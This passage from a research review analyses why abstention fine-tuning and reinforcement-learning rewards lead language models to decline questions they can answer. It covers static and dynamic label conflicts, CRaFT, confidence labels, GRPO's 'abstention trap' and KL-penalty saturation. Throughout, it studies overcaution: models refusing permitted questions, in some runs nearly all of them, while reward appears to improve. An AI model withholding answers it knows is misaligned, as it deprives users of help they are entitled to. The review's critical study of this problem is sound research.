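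That model still chose which questions to decline far better than chance, and its published scores imply that it avoided more wrong answers than it lost correct ones. But after a change to about 3% of the training questions, it declined nearly half of the questions that the original model could answer.

### Similar questions with opposite labels

Zhu and colleagues give two explanations for the loss of known facts. The first, which they call static conflict, is the canal problem from the start of this section. A model represents each question as a long list of numbers, and questions that it treats as alike have similar lists. If the training target is the answer for one of two similar questions and "I don't know" for the other, training on one works against training on the other.

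To measure how often this happens, Zhu and colleagues take each question labelled "I don't know" and find the most similar question that kept its answer. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction. The conflict rate is the share of "I don't know" questions whose closest match exceeds a similarity threshold τ:

CRSS = (1/|D_idk|) × Σ 1[ max cos(rᵢ, rⱼ) > τ ].

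The sum runs over D_idk, the set of questions labelled "I don't know", and the maximum runs over the questions that kept their answers. Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the internal representations of the two questions being compared, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If 30 of 100 "I don't know" questions have a match above the threshold τ, the conflict rate is 30%. With τ set to 0.97, Zhu and colleagues found substantial conflict across their models and datasets.

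Such conflicts come from the labelling. If the cut-off is 50%, a question with a 51% chance of success keeps its answer and one with a 49% chance gets "I don't know", even though the model is in nearly the same state for both. Any single cut-off creates such pairs, and a dataset with many borderline questions will contain many of them. In their appendix, they argue instead that the conflicts arise because a tiny change in the representation can make the probability of the correct answer jump. This is not quite right, since the function that turns representations into probabilities is smooth.

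The conflict rate also tends to rise with dataset size, because a larger set of answered questions is more likely to contain a close match. A high rate doesn't prove that conflict causes over-abstention. A better test is to see whether retraining without the conflicts lets the model keep more of its correct answers.

### Labels that go out of date

The second explanation, dynamic conflict, is that the labels describe the model as it was before training. If fine-tuning makes an answer easier to produce, a question that was unknown at the start may become known during training. Because its label is still "I don't know", training then suppresses an answer the model could give.

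Zhu and colleagues looked for such changes with the rehearsal test described earlier. Fine-tuning on 1,000 already-known questions raised the probability of the correct answer on 69% of the initially unknown MMLU questions. That share varied little with the size of the rehearsal set, staying between 63% and 69% as the set grew from 200 questions to 1,629. On TriviaQA, the share was 12% with 200 questions and 23% with 8,000.

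After standard abstention fine-tuning, the share of questions Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered correctly fell by 21.4 points on TriviaQA but only 2.9 points on MMLU. If stale labels were the main cause of over-abstention, the drop should have been larger on MMLU.

This comparison suggests that stale labels are not the main reason for the large losses on TriviaQA, despite two weaknesses. The TriviaQA measure misses small improvements, and Zhu and colleagues updated the whole model for TriviaQA but only a small set of added weights for MMLU.

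### Wrong labels, and too many of one kind

An "I don't know" label can also be wrong from the start. Zhu and colleagues describe R-Tuning as asking each question once, while Gao and colleagues describe it as sampling several replies and relabelling the uncertain questions. The difference matters for borderline cases. If a tester samples one reply to a question that the model gets right 70% of the time, there is a 30% chance that the question gets labelled "I don't know". If the tester samples ten replies and applies the label only when fewer than five are correct, the chance drops to about 5%.

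Strict marking adds errors that more sampling can't remove. For questions without answer options, Zhu and colleagues marked a reply correct only if it matched the answer key exactly, and Gao and colleagues note that such keys often omit valid wordings. A model that always answers "George Gordon Byron" when the key lists only "Lord Byron" could therefore learn to decline a question it gets right.

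Sometimes the answer key is doubtful. Yang and colleagues cite a TriviaQA question about whether Thomas Edison was afraid of the dark. According to the key, he was, but they point out that there is no conclusive evidence either way.

The share of "I don't know" examples in the training data is another possible cause. Zhu and colleagues used four of them for every example with an answer, but before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got about two TriviaQA questions right for every one it got wrong. If the training questions resembled the test questions, the ratio of unknown to known questions was about eight times as high in training as it would be in ordinary use.

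The effect on borderline questions could be large. Suppose a group of questions look alike to the model, and it knows the answers to 80% of them. In the training mix, about 33% of such questions would be paired with an answer and the rest with "I don't know". A model that learned these proportions faithfully would decline to answer any of them. It would answer a group like this only if it knew more than about 89% of the answers, which is the abstention threshold for an error penalty of 8. The training mix therefore has the same effect as that penalty, although nobody chose it.

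Real models don't follow this calculation closely. After the training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right on about 77% of the TriviaQA questions it answered, whereas an ideal learner with that threshold would have been right on at least 89%. With the same stated mix of examples, it declined about 41% of TriviaQA questions but only about 15% of MMLU questions. The share of "I don't know" examples can make a model abstain more often, but it doesn't determine the abstention rate.

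Yang and colleagues varied the cut-off for treating a question as known. As they raised it, the model declined more of the questions it would have got wrong and more of those it would have got right. Neither they nor Zhu and colleagues varied label noise or the share of "I don't know" examples while holding everything else fixed.

### Filtering the training examples

Zhu and colleagues address the two conflicts with a method called CRaFT. For each question, it measures how likely the model is to be correct and how certain the model is, whether or not it is correct. For multiple choice, certainty is the negative entropy of the model's probabilities for the options, Σ p log p. It is 0 when all the probability falls on one option and about −1.39 when four options share it equally. For other questions, certainty is the average similarity between ten sampled replies.

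CRaFT then builds the training set as follows:

1. Run the rehearsal test and discard every unknown question on which the model's success rate rose or stayed the same.
2. Rank the known questions by certainty and keep the most certain ones, with their answers.
3. Rank the remaining unknown questions by certainty and keep the least certain ones, labelled "I don't know".
4. Fine-tune the original model on the result.

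Step 1 removes labels that are likely to become outdated. Steps 2 and 3 remove borderline questions, so fewer pairs of similar questions have opposite labels. Zhu and colleagues confirm that the conflict rate falls.

Few questions pass the filter. In the rehearsal run with 1,000 questions, only 1,604 of the MMLU questions that started below 50% failed to improve. Yet Zhu and colleagues say they used 5,000 MMLU examples, with four "I don't know" labels for every answer, which requires 4,000 "I don't know" examples. Either their cut-off for an unknown question was higher than 50% or they used a different mix for this model.

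CRaFT beat standard abstention fine-tuning on the Truthful Helpfulness Score, which CRaFT's developers devised, in all eight comparisons (two models on four tests). But in seven of the eight, the model gave fewer correct answers. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the percentage correct before the slash and the percentage wrong after it.

| Test | Original model | Standard fine-tuning | CRaFT | Further correct answers lost per further error avoided |
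|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 | 0.88 |
| ARC-Challenge | 80.6 / 19.5 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 12.7 | 1.51 |
| TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 | 0.83 |
| Natural Questions | 40.3 / 59.7 | 17.2 / 25.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 | (answered more) |

On MMLU, CRaFT had a Truthful Helpfulness Score of 34.0, compared with 20.4 for standard fine-tuning, even though it gave fewer correct answers (53.3% against 63.9%). It scored higher because, for this model, the metric subtracts about two points for each wrong answer and adds one for each correct answer. If the penalty for a wrong answer (λ) is reduced to 1, CRaFT's lead narrows to 43.7 against 42.3. If λ is 0.5, CRaFT scores 48.5, below both standard fine-tuning (53.1) and the original model (about 50.3).

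CRaFT makes the model more selective about what it answers, but it doesn't generally make it abstain less. On MMLU, the share of its answers that were correct rose from about 75% with standard fine-tuning to 85%, which helps someone who needs reliable answers. A user who can easily check answers would be better off with standard fine-tuning. Part of the abstention also comes from the test prompt, since inviting the untrained model to say "I don't know" alone cut its correct MMLU answers to 50.0%.

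Zhu and colleagues also tested the two filters separately. On MMLU, removing only the questions that improved in rehearsal gave 62.1% correct and 18.4% wrong, while selecting only by certainty gave 57.5% and 15.3%. Most of the added caution therefore seems to come from the certainty filter, probably because it discards questions the model answers correctly but with low certainty. Nearly all the low-certainty questions left in the training set are then labelled "I don't know", so the model may learn to abstain whenever its certainty is low.

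The paper reports that the certainty filter alone brought significant gains on both kinds of test. That holds for MMLU, but on TriviaQA the same model's score fell from 18.8 with standard fine-tuning to 12.8. The older Llama-2-7B-Chat scored higher on ARC-Challenge with either filter alone than with both. The results are better evidence for filtering in general than for either explanation of the conflicts.

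### Labels that carry more information

Yang and colleagues kept the borderline questions but changed their labels. Their simplest scheme labels a question with a sentence declining to answer if fewer than one in ten of the model's replies are correct.

Their confidence schemes use the same cut-off but put a statement of confidence before each retained answer. One version uses percentages, and the other uses phrases that range from "I'm really not sure about this, but" to "I'm absolutely certain that". If three out of ten replies to a question are correct, the model thus learns to hedge its answer instead of answering plainly or abstaining.

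The multi-sample scheme turns each question into ten training examples by keeping the model's correct replies and replacing the wrong ones with refusals. A question with nine correct replies becomes nine answers and one refusal, so the share of answers reflects the model's chance of answering correctly.

The table gives the results for Llama 2-Chat 13B on TriviaQA.

| Training labels | Accuracy (%) | Share declined of questions the original got right (%) | Share declined of questions neither version got right (%) |
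|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 73.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Single cut-off | 71.3 | 9.9 | 47.7 |
| Confidence in percentages | 69.8 | 12.4 | 61.1 |
| Confidence in words | 73.3 | 10.7 | 58.9 |
| Multi-sample | 68.9 | 15.9 | 67.7 |

These losses are far smaller than most in the other studies. When the model expressed its confidence in words, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, and the model declined more than half of the questions that neither version got right.

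The multi-sample scheme produced the most caution. This may be partly because Yang and colleagues tested the model with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word. Suppose six of ten replies are correct but begin in three different ways, two replies each, while the other four are replaced with the same refusal. The refusal is then the most common opening, at 40%. With greedy decoding, a model that had learned these proportions would decline the question every time, even though it had a 60% chance of being right.

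The losses are small partly because Yang and colleagues count correct answers as accurate even when they come with a phrase of refusal. On 1,000 simple questions that the original model had answered correctly, the grader recorded refusals from the multi-sample model on 9.4%, but only 3.8% of its replies lacked the correct answer. At least 5.6% therefore contained both a refusal and the correct answer, so on these questions the model hedged more often than it withheld the answer.

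Some models had larger losses. Among three 2023 models trained to express confidence in words, TriviaQA accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.2% for Baichuan2-Chat-7B and from 41.9% to 38.2% for InternLM-Chat-7B, but rose from 44.4% to 49.6% for Qwen-Chat-7B. On a subset of Natural Questions, the multi-sample version of Llama declined to answer 24.4% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, and the version trained to express confidence in words declined 13.6%.

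Yang and colleagues' results differ most from Zhu and colleagues' for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which both groups trained on TriviaQA. Its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.1% when Yang and colleagues trained it to state its confidence in words, and from 54.0% to 41.3% with Zhu and colleagues' standard method. The starting accuracies differ because the groups used different prompts and scoring rules.

The training also differed in several ways that could each reduce over-abstention. Yang and colleagues labelled a question unknown only if all ten replies failed, and by their account the model could hardly be expected to answer only about a quarter of their training questions. Zhu and colleagues report that 80% of their training examples were "I don't know" examples. Their learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, was also 20 times as high as Yang and colleagues'. No published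 comparison here separates these factors, so the confidence labels may explain only part of the difference in over-abstention.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether the training made the model generally less useful. They gave it 1,320 requests, such as writing a summary, correcting code or drafting an email, and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 10. The average was 8.62 for the original model, 8.61 after training it to state its confidence in words, and 8.56 after multi-sample training. The largest change was on coding requests, where the rating fell from 6.11 to about 5.7 for both trained versions.

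The results are reassuring about those tasks, but the test is a weak measure of over-abstention. Few of the requests ask for a fact that the model might decline to give, so a model could withhold a tenth of the facts it knows and still keep its rating for emails. Yang and colleagues also left out the instruction that permits the model to say it can't answer, which they had used in training and in the question-answering tests.

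Yang and colleagues also found some evidence in favour of abstention labels. As a comparison, they trained the model to give the official answer to every question, including those it didn't know. This version's accuracy on the 1,000 simple questions fell to 87.7%, while all the versions with abstention labels stayed above 95%. They suggest that forcing a model to answer beyond its knowledge teaches it to make things up. So "I don't know" labels may protect some known facts even as they suppress others.

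### Choosing examples by their effect on the model

Other repairs use the training process itself to decide which examples matter. Each example has a gradient, the direction in which it pushes the model's internal settings. GRAIT, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, uses gradients to select and weight examples. Gao and colleagues are sceptical of this family of methods because the labels still come from a fixed snapshot of one model's knowledge.

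Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether changing an example's weight is even an effective way to change abstention. They used influence functions, which estimate how a slight increase in one example's weight would affect a chosen behaviour. Their formula is

influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Here θ is the model's parameters, L is its training loss on example z, and H describes the curvature of the overall training loss. The function f measures the probability the model assigns to a set of suitable abstentions. A positive value predicts that giving z more weight would make the model abstain more on those questions.

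Researchers ranked the training examples of four open models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, and selected 2.5% from each end of the ranking. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Replacing their answers with abstentions had a much stronger effect. For OLMo2-7B, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined rose from 46.9% to 63.3%. Rewriting the same number of randomly chosen examples in the same way raised it to only 50.2%.

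Luo and colleagues report that precision, the share of abstentions that fell on unanswerable questions, dropped from 77.0% to 67.7% for OLMo2-7B. A larger share of the model's abstentions therefore fell on questions that do have answers. They describe their method as having "a minor over-refusal penalty".

The underlying counts look less minor. For every 100 unanswerable questions in the test, the original model declined about 47 of them and 14 answerable ones. After the rewriting, it declined about 63 and 30. Each additional justified abstention thus came with roughly one additional abstention on an answerable question. In the most effective version for each of the four models, justified abstentions rose by 14 to 21 and abstentions on answerable questions by 12 to 20. (The model may not have known the answers to all of the answerable questions, so some of these extra abstentions may have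 been sensible.)

Luo and colleagues chose the examples by their effect on questions that nobody can answer or that rest on a false premise, so the experiment doesn't test the boundary between known and unknown facts. But it shows that a few abstention labels can change a model's behaviour well beyond the questions given those labels, and that the choice of examples matters more than their weight.

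The models abstained less when Luo and colleagues instead replaced the selected answers with replies that encouraged answering. The same approach might get an overly cautious model to state facts it knows again, if researchers can find examples that restore correct answers without also restoring wrong ones.

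## How rewards for abstaining can silence correct answers

In abstention fine-tuning, developers decide before training which questions the model should decline. Reinforcement learning doesn't need these fixed labels, because a grader scores the model's replies throughout training. If the model learns an answer halfway through, that answer starts to earn a higher reward. But a reward for abstaining can still push a model to decline questions it could answer, and in some experiments the model ended up declining almost everything.

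### How the reward compares replies

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, combined the usual ternary reward (+1, 0 and −1) with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method. For each question, the model writes a group of replies and a grader scores them. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each reply:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

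Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every reply in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Suppose the model writes eight replies, of which six are wrong and two are abstentions. The mean reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so

- each abstention gets (0 + 0.75) / 0.433 = +1.73
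- each wrong answer gets (−1 + 0.75) / 0.433 = −0.58.

Training therefore makes the model more likely to abstain. That is right if the model has no chance of answering correctly, but you can't tell from the group whether it could learn the answer. Training can reinforce a correct answer only if one appears in the group. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would fail six times in a row about 12% of the time, and a model with a 10% chance would do so about 53% of the time.

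In a group like this, the size of the reward for abstaining makes no difference as long as abstaining earns more than a wrong answer. If an abstention earned −0.99 instead of 0, dividing by the much smaller standard deviation would give the same advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. Under a binary reward, where abstentions and wrong answers earn the same, the group would have no effect.

A single correct answer doesn't reverse the pressure. With one correct reply, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the correct reply gets an advantage of +2.12, but each abstention still gets +0.71. Under the ternary reward, abstaining has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones, which matches the 50% threshold for λ = 1. (Wei and colleagues use the name "anti-abstention" for every group that contains an abstention and a correct answer, but it fits only when most of the attempts are correct.)

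### The abstention trap

Each group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions makes abstaining more likely, so later groups contain fewer answers. Once every reply is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and learning stops. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on Natural Questions with three batch sizes (64, 128 and 256). Under the ternary reward, the share of correct replies dropped early in all three runs. At the smallest batch size, the model soon declined every question.

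Even a tiny reward for abstaining can lead a model to withhold answers it would have gotten right. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions that require several searches of Wikipedia. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.05, so answering had the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being correct was above 5%. The trained model declined 99.9% of the questions and got none right. When abstaining earned nothing, the model declined 1.7% and got 49.3% right.

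This fits the arithmetic of group normalisation. Under this reward, one correct reply in a group of eight would be enough to give abstaining a negative advantage, so the groups with no correct reply probably caused the collapse. In those groups, abstaining gets the same advantage after normalisation whether its reward is 0.05 or 0.9.

The result also depended on the starting model. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples of searching and reasoning written by a stronger model, a larger reward of 0.2 for abstaining didn't cause a collapse. The model declined 23.9% of the questions and answered 48.8% correctly, compared with 55.2% when abstaining earned nothing. A model that can already do the task produces fewer groups in which every attempt fails.

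The difference was similar when training included no reward for abstaining and 30% of the training questions were unanswerable. The model without the preliminary fine-tuning then declined 52.2% of the test questions, and the model with it declined 1.8%.

#### Results on Natural Questions

In many runs with the ternary reward, the model stops well short of abstaining on every question. The table shows Gao and colleagues' results on Natural Questions. KARL is their proposed fix, and the score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong.

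| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: correct / wrong / declined (%) | Score at λ = 1 | Qwen2.5-7B: correct / wrong / declined (%) | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | −16.6 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 | −21.5 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 12.6 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 | −26.0 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 23.4 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 | 6.8 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.0 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 | 2.1 |

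Compared with the untrained Llama, the ternary version looks very selective. It gave 3.8 fewer correct answers and 43.8 fewer errors per hundred questions, so r is 0.09, against a random baseline of 0.70.

With the same training questions, the binary reward raised Llama's correct answers to 56.3%, 21.4 points higher than the ternary reward did. Measured against the binary-reward model, r is 0.66 and the random baseline is 1.29. Most of the 21.4 points were therefore answers that training could have made reliable, not ones the original model already gave consistently, so comparing the model before and after training misses this kind of loss.

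Qwen lost more of what it already had. Its correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%, and it declined 83.0% of the questions.

KARL recovers some of the lost answers but still gives fewer correct ones than the binary reward, by 13.6 points for Llama and 10.7 for Qwen. Which reward scores highest depends on the error penalty, λ. For Llama, the binary reward scores highest when λ is below about 0.5, KARL between 0.5 and 1.5, and the ternary reward above that. For Qwen, the ternary reward overtakes KARL at about 0.75, so at λ = 1 the ternary-trained model scores higher even though it declines 83% of questions. Gao and colleagues rank KARL well ahead of the ternary reward for Qwen (51.3 against 26.0) because they use Rely, which gives little credit for so many abstentions.

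The model also became more cautious on other tasks. On ARC-Challenge, the ternary reward cut Llama's correct answers from 81.7% to 71.9% and its errors from 18.0% to 10.0%. Correct answers therefore fell more than errors did. KARL cut errors almost as far, to 10.9%, and still got 80.0% right. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems, the ternary version declined 28.1% of the questions, and its correct answers fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. These losses are serious, but the drop on ARC-Challenge is much smaller than the one R-Tuning caused.

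### Why the pull back towards answering can vanish

Developers usually penalize a model for drifting too far from its starting point during reinforcement learning. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities have changed. One might expect this penalty to stop a model that normally answers questions from declining them all.

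Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, argue that the penalty loses its force exactly when the model most needs it. They treat the choice between answering and abstaining as a gate. The model answers with probability

σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ),

where v is an internal score. A score of 2 gives an 88% chance of answering, 0 gives 50%, and −9.2 gives about 0.01%. The slope of this function, σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), is close to zero when the model almost always answers or almost always abstains. The gate is then said to be saturated.

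If the model has a chance q of being correct, the expected score from answering is m(q) = (1 + λ)q − λ, as in the scoring rule from the first section. A small change in v changes the expected reward at the rate σ′(v)m(q). The KL penalty changes at the rate

d/dv KL(current gate ‖ starting gate) = σ′(v)(v − v₀),

where v₀ is the starting score. If β is the strength of the penalty, the total push on the gate is

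σ′(v) × [m(q) − β(v − v₀)].

Both terms are multiplied by σ′(v), so the gradients from the reward and the penalty both approach zero as the probability of answering does.

If a model starts with an 88% chance of answering and β = 0.01, the penalty pulls v back toward its starting value with a force of about 0.005 once that chance has fallen to 50%. At a 0.01% chance, v is more than five times as far from its starting value, but the pull is only about 0.00001.

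The total penalty for never answering is also small. For this model it is β × ln(1/0.12), or about 0.02 points per question. Che and colleagues show that swapping the two models in the KL penalty, which the standard method does not do, would keep the chance of answering above a floor.

#### When known questions go silent

A vanishing penalty doesn't by itself explain why a model would decline questions it can answer. Che and colleagues identify three conditions that must all hold:

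- Answering every training question would lose points on average, because the average chance of success is below the abstention threshold.
- The questions share a limited internal signal (a "bounded readout"), so a push towards abstaining on one question also affects others.
- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

Within the class of models they analyse, removing any one of these prevents the collapse.

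One simulation shows how the conditions work together. Half the questions have a 90% chance of success and half have a 20% chance, with λ = 4.5. Answering earns an average of +0.45 points on the easy questions and −3.4 on the hard ones. With a separate gate for each question, training would lead the model to answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones. With a shared gate, the larger losses on the hard questions push v down for both kinds. After 10,000 steps the model answered no questions, although with the clearest signal tested, the best policy would have answered 46.9% of them.

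At λ = 1, answering the same questions would earn +0.8 and −0.6. Answering everything then gains 0.1 points on average, so the first condition fails and the model doesn't collapse.

During this collapse, the model's average reward rises towards zero because abstentions, which always earn 0, replace answers that lose points. A developer who tracks only the reward would see steady improvement, even though the model was answering fewer and fewer questions until it answered almost none.

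#### How group normalisation changes the threshold

GRPO creates a separate problem once answers become rare, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a group of eight contains one answer and seven abstentions. The answer's advantage is +√7, or +2.65, if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1, 4.5 or 9.

The average push is then proportional to 2q − 1, which changes sign at q = 1/2. At λ = 4.5, the model should answer only when its chance of success is above 82%, but training in these groups favours answering whenever that chance is above 50%. When the chance is between those figures, the normalised reward encourages abstaining if answers are common and answering if they are rare. Che and colleagues calculate that, with a separate gate for each question, the chance of answering settles at roughly one in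 G, where G is the number of replies in a group. How often the model answers such questions therefore depends on the group size rather than on the penalty the developer chose.

This shift makes the model answer too often, which is the opposite of over-abstention. Developers therefore can't rely on adjusting λ to move the threshold and correct an over-cautious or over-confident model. The problem disappears at λ = 1, because the intended threshold is already 50%.

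Discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling new ones, as some versions of GRPO do, doesn't prevent the collapse either. The model gets fewer but larger updates, and the average effect of the reward per sampled reply stays the same.

### Testing the collapse in real models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with questions from TriviaQA and PopQA (questions about entities ranging from famous to obscure). They mixed questions the model usually got right with questions it usually got wrong, in proportions that made answering everything a losing strategy. The model's first token had to be either a marker that started an answer or one that ended the reply as a refusal, so the researchers could read the exact probability that it would answer.

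The training method didn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so group normalisation couldn't have caused the result. The test used 500 questions outside the training set that the model could answer reliably. Within ten training steps, the median chance of answering them fell from 100% to 0.8% or less. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.002%. All three runs gave the same result.

When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training, so it hadn't lost the ability to answer correctly. This is a clear case of over-abstention because the test compares how often the model abstained with its accuracy when forced to answer at the same point in training.

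In a control experiment, Che and colleagues repeated the training with the same random choices and KL penalty, but removed the reward signal from the questions the model usually got wrong. The median chance of answering the 500 known questions stayed at 100%. In the original training, errors on hard questions had therefore led the model to abstain on easy ones.

Measurements at the end of training also matched the theory. In the collapsed model, the reward gradient was zero and the gradient of the KL penalty was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control, the reward gradient had a size of 108.

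The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 collapsed by step 10 and stayed almost silent for about 6,000 steps, but unlike the others, it then began to answer again. By the end, the median chance of answering a known question was back at 100%, but the average was only 65%, so the model still declined many of them. This was a single run, and many developers would have stopped training long before the recovery.

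Che and colleagues extend their theorem from a simple gate to whole replies only when separate parameters control the content of answers and refusals. Ordinary transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, use the same parameters for both, and Che and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't cover them. The evidence that a transformer can collapse in this way is therefore experimental.

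The experiments are also narrow. Both models belong to one family, the researchers built the question mix to meet the first condition, and the forced opening token made abstaining a two-way choice. Nobody has tested whether the same mechanism operates when a model can decline in its own words, although such models can also collapse, as they did in runs by Gao and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues.

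### Training that reduced errors without a collapse

Wei and colleagues got much better results from the same ternary reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. They tested the models with and without retrieved documents on CRAG, Natural Questions and two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The table gives averages over the four tests, and r compares the ternary reward with the binary one.

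| Model | Prompt only: correct / wrong (%) | Binary reward: correct / wrong (%) | Ternary reward: correct / wrong (%) | r | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Llama, documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 | 0.27 | 1.09 |
| Qwen, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
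| Qwen, documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 | 0.29 | 0.96 |

Models trained with the ternary reward still gave 6 to 10 fewer correct answers per hundred questions than those trained with the binary reward, but they avoided several errors for each correct answer lost. With documents, Llama gave more correct answers after ternary-reward training than before it. On CRAG alone, its correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6% while its errors fell from 43.5% to 19.4%.

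The caution mostly didn't carry over to a different kind of task, the school math problems in GSM8K. After the same training, Llama declined to answer only 2.7% of these problems, and its correct answers rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. Fine-tuning on "I don't know" labels from the same training data made it decline to answer 91.3% of them.

Wei and colleagues also looked at CRAG questions that almost no method got right. The ternary version of Llama declined 84.5% of them and got the other 15.5% wrong, while the binary version was wrong nearly every time. They conclude that the model abstains only when it lacks knowledge, but these questions can't show that because there were almost no correct answers to lose. The comparison with the binary reward is a better test, and it shows that some correct answers were lost.

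Changing the reward for abstaining didn't cause a collapse either. On CRAG with documents, a reward of −0.5 gave 57.7% correct answers and 26.9% wrong answers, and a reward of 0 gave 56.6% and 19.4%. Raising the reward to +0.5 reduced wrong answers only to 15.8% and cut correct answers to 50.5%, a loss of 1.7 correct answers for every wrong answer avoided.

#### Why the results differ

Che and colleagues see no contradiction with their theory. They point out that TruthRL uses λ = 1, where group normalisation leaves the threshold unchanged. They also suggest that carefully selecting training questions or adding retrieved documents may make answering worthwhile on average, so that the first condition for collapse is not met.

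Wei and colleagues' figures support this explanation when documents are available, since Llama got more CRAG questions right than wrong before training. Without documents, it got 40.1% right and 44.5% wrong. If the training questions were similar, answering all of them would have lost points, so the first condition would have been met. Yet after training, Llama still got 38.7% right and declined 45.0%, so it hadn't collapsed into always declining.

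The size of the losses may matter. Without documents, the binary-trained Llama answered every CRAG question and would have scored about −14 points per hundred at λ = 1, whereas answering everything in Che and colleagues' simulation scored about −148. A transformer's internal signals may also separate known from unknown questions better than a single bounded readout does, in which case the second condition would fail. No experiment that changes one factor at a time directly supports either explanation.

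Gao and colleagues used the same method and the same two models as Wei and colleagues, but saw much larger drops in correct answers. On Natural Questions without documents, their Llama model trained with the ternary reward got 34.9% right and declined 53.6%, while Wei and colleagues' got 43.8% right and declined 25.3%. The groups used different training data (one used Natural Questions, the other CRAG) and may have used different prompts. Gao and colleagues' runs also show that batch size alone can determine whether a model collapses, so the ternary reward has no single typical result.

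### Changing how abstentions earn rewards

To avoid discouraging correct answers, Wei and colleagues tried rewarding abstention only on questions the model couldn't answer. Before training, they sampled 256 replies to each question, and if none was correct, abstaining earned +1. Adding this to the ternary reward lowered the score on CRAG with documents from 37.2 to 32.7. They suggest that the labels for which questions the model couldn't answer went out of date as it learned, which can also happen in abstention fine-tuning.

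KARL resets the rewards for abstaining each time it samples a group of replies. If at least one reply in the group is correct, correct answers earn +1 and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1. Wrong answers earn −1 in both cases.

This rule doesn't remove the trap, because in a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, each wrong answer still gets an advantage of −0.58 and each abstention gets +1.73. When Gao and colleagues used the rule on its own throughout training, Llama answered 36.0% of Natural Questions correctly and declined 50.0%, close to the result for the ordinary ternary reward.

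KARL therefore divides training into two stages:

1. Half of the questions use a binary reward, under which abstentions and wrong answers both earn 0. The other half use the KARL rule.
2. All the questions use the KARL rule.

In the first stage, groups with no correct answer have no effect on training for half of the questions, so the model can learn more answers before the pressure to abstain increases. Such groups still affect training on the other half, which keeps the model from ceasing to abstain. After this stage alone, Llama answered 50.6% of questions correctly and 31.4% incorrectly, and declined 18.0%. The second stage prevented another 14.7 errors per hundred questions but lost 7.9 correct answers, so it is worthwhile at λ = 1 but not when λ is below about 0.54.

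The balance in the first stage matters. When Gao and colleagues used only the binary reward there, the model stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward. The model finished with 55.5% of its answers correct and 44.5% wrong.

KARL also creates an implicit abstention threshold, which discourages guessing more as abstentions become more common. In a group of eight with seven attempts and one abstention, the average advantage favours answering when each attempt has more than about a 22% chance of success. With one attempt and seven abstentions, that chance must exceed 50%.

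#### Penalising excess abstention

Zhang and colleagues' method, AWA-RL, adjusts the reward for each question and for each batch. They first measure how often a model trained without abstention answers a question correctly. If that success rate is p, the base reward for abstaining is

R = 1 − p^γ,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that they call the "courage" factor. (They treat any p below 0.05 as 0.05.) A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. For a question with p = 0.3, abstaining earns 0.7 if γ = 1, so the model should abstain. If γ = 0.2, abstaining earns only about 0.21 and the model should answer. Across all questions, lowering γ from 1 to 0.2 moves the break-even chance of success from 50% to about 25%.

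The method then compares the share of abstentions in the batch with the share these success rates imply, and lowers the reward for abstaining if the model abstains too often. If the expected share is 20% and the actual share is 60%, abstaining on the question with a base reward of 0.21 now earns about −0.39, which is less than a wrong answer earns. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions therefore have a negative advantage. This addresses the trap directly, because the advantages in such groups depend on the order of the rewards, not their size.

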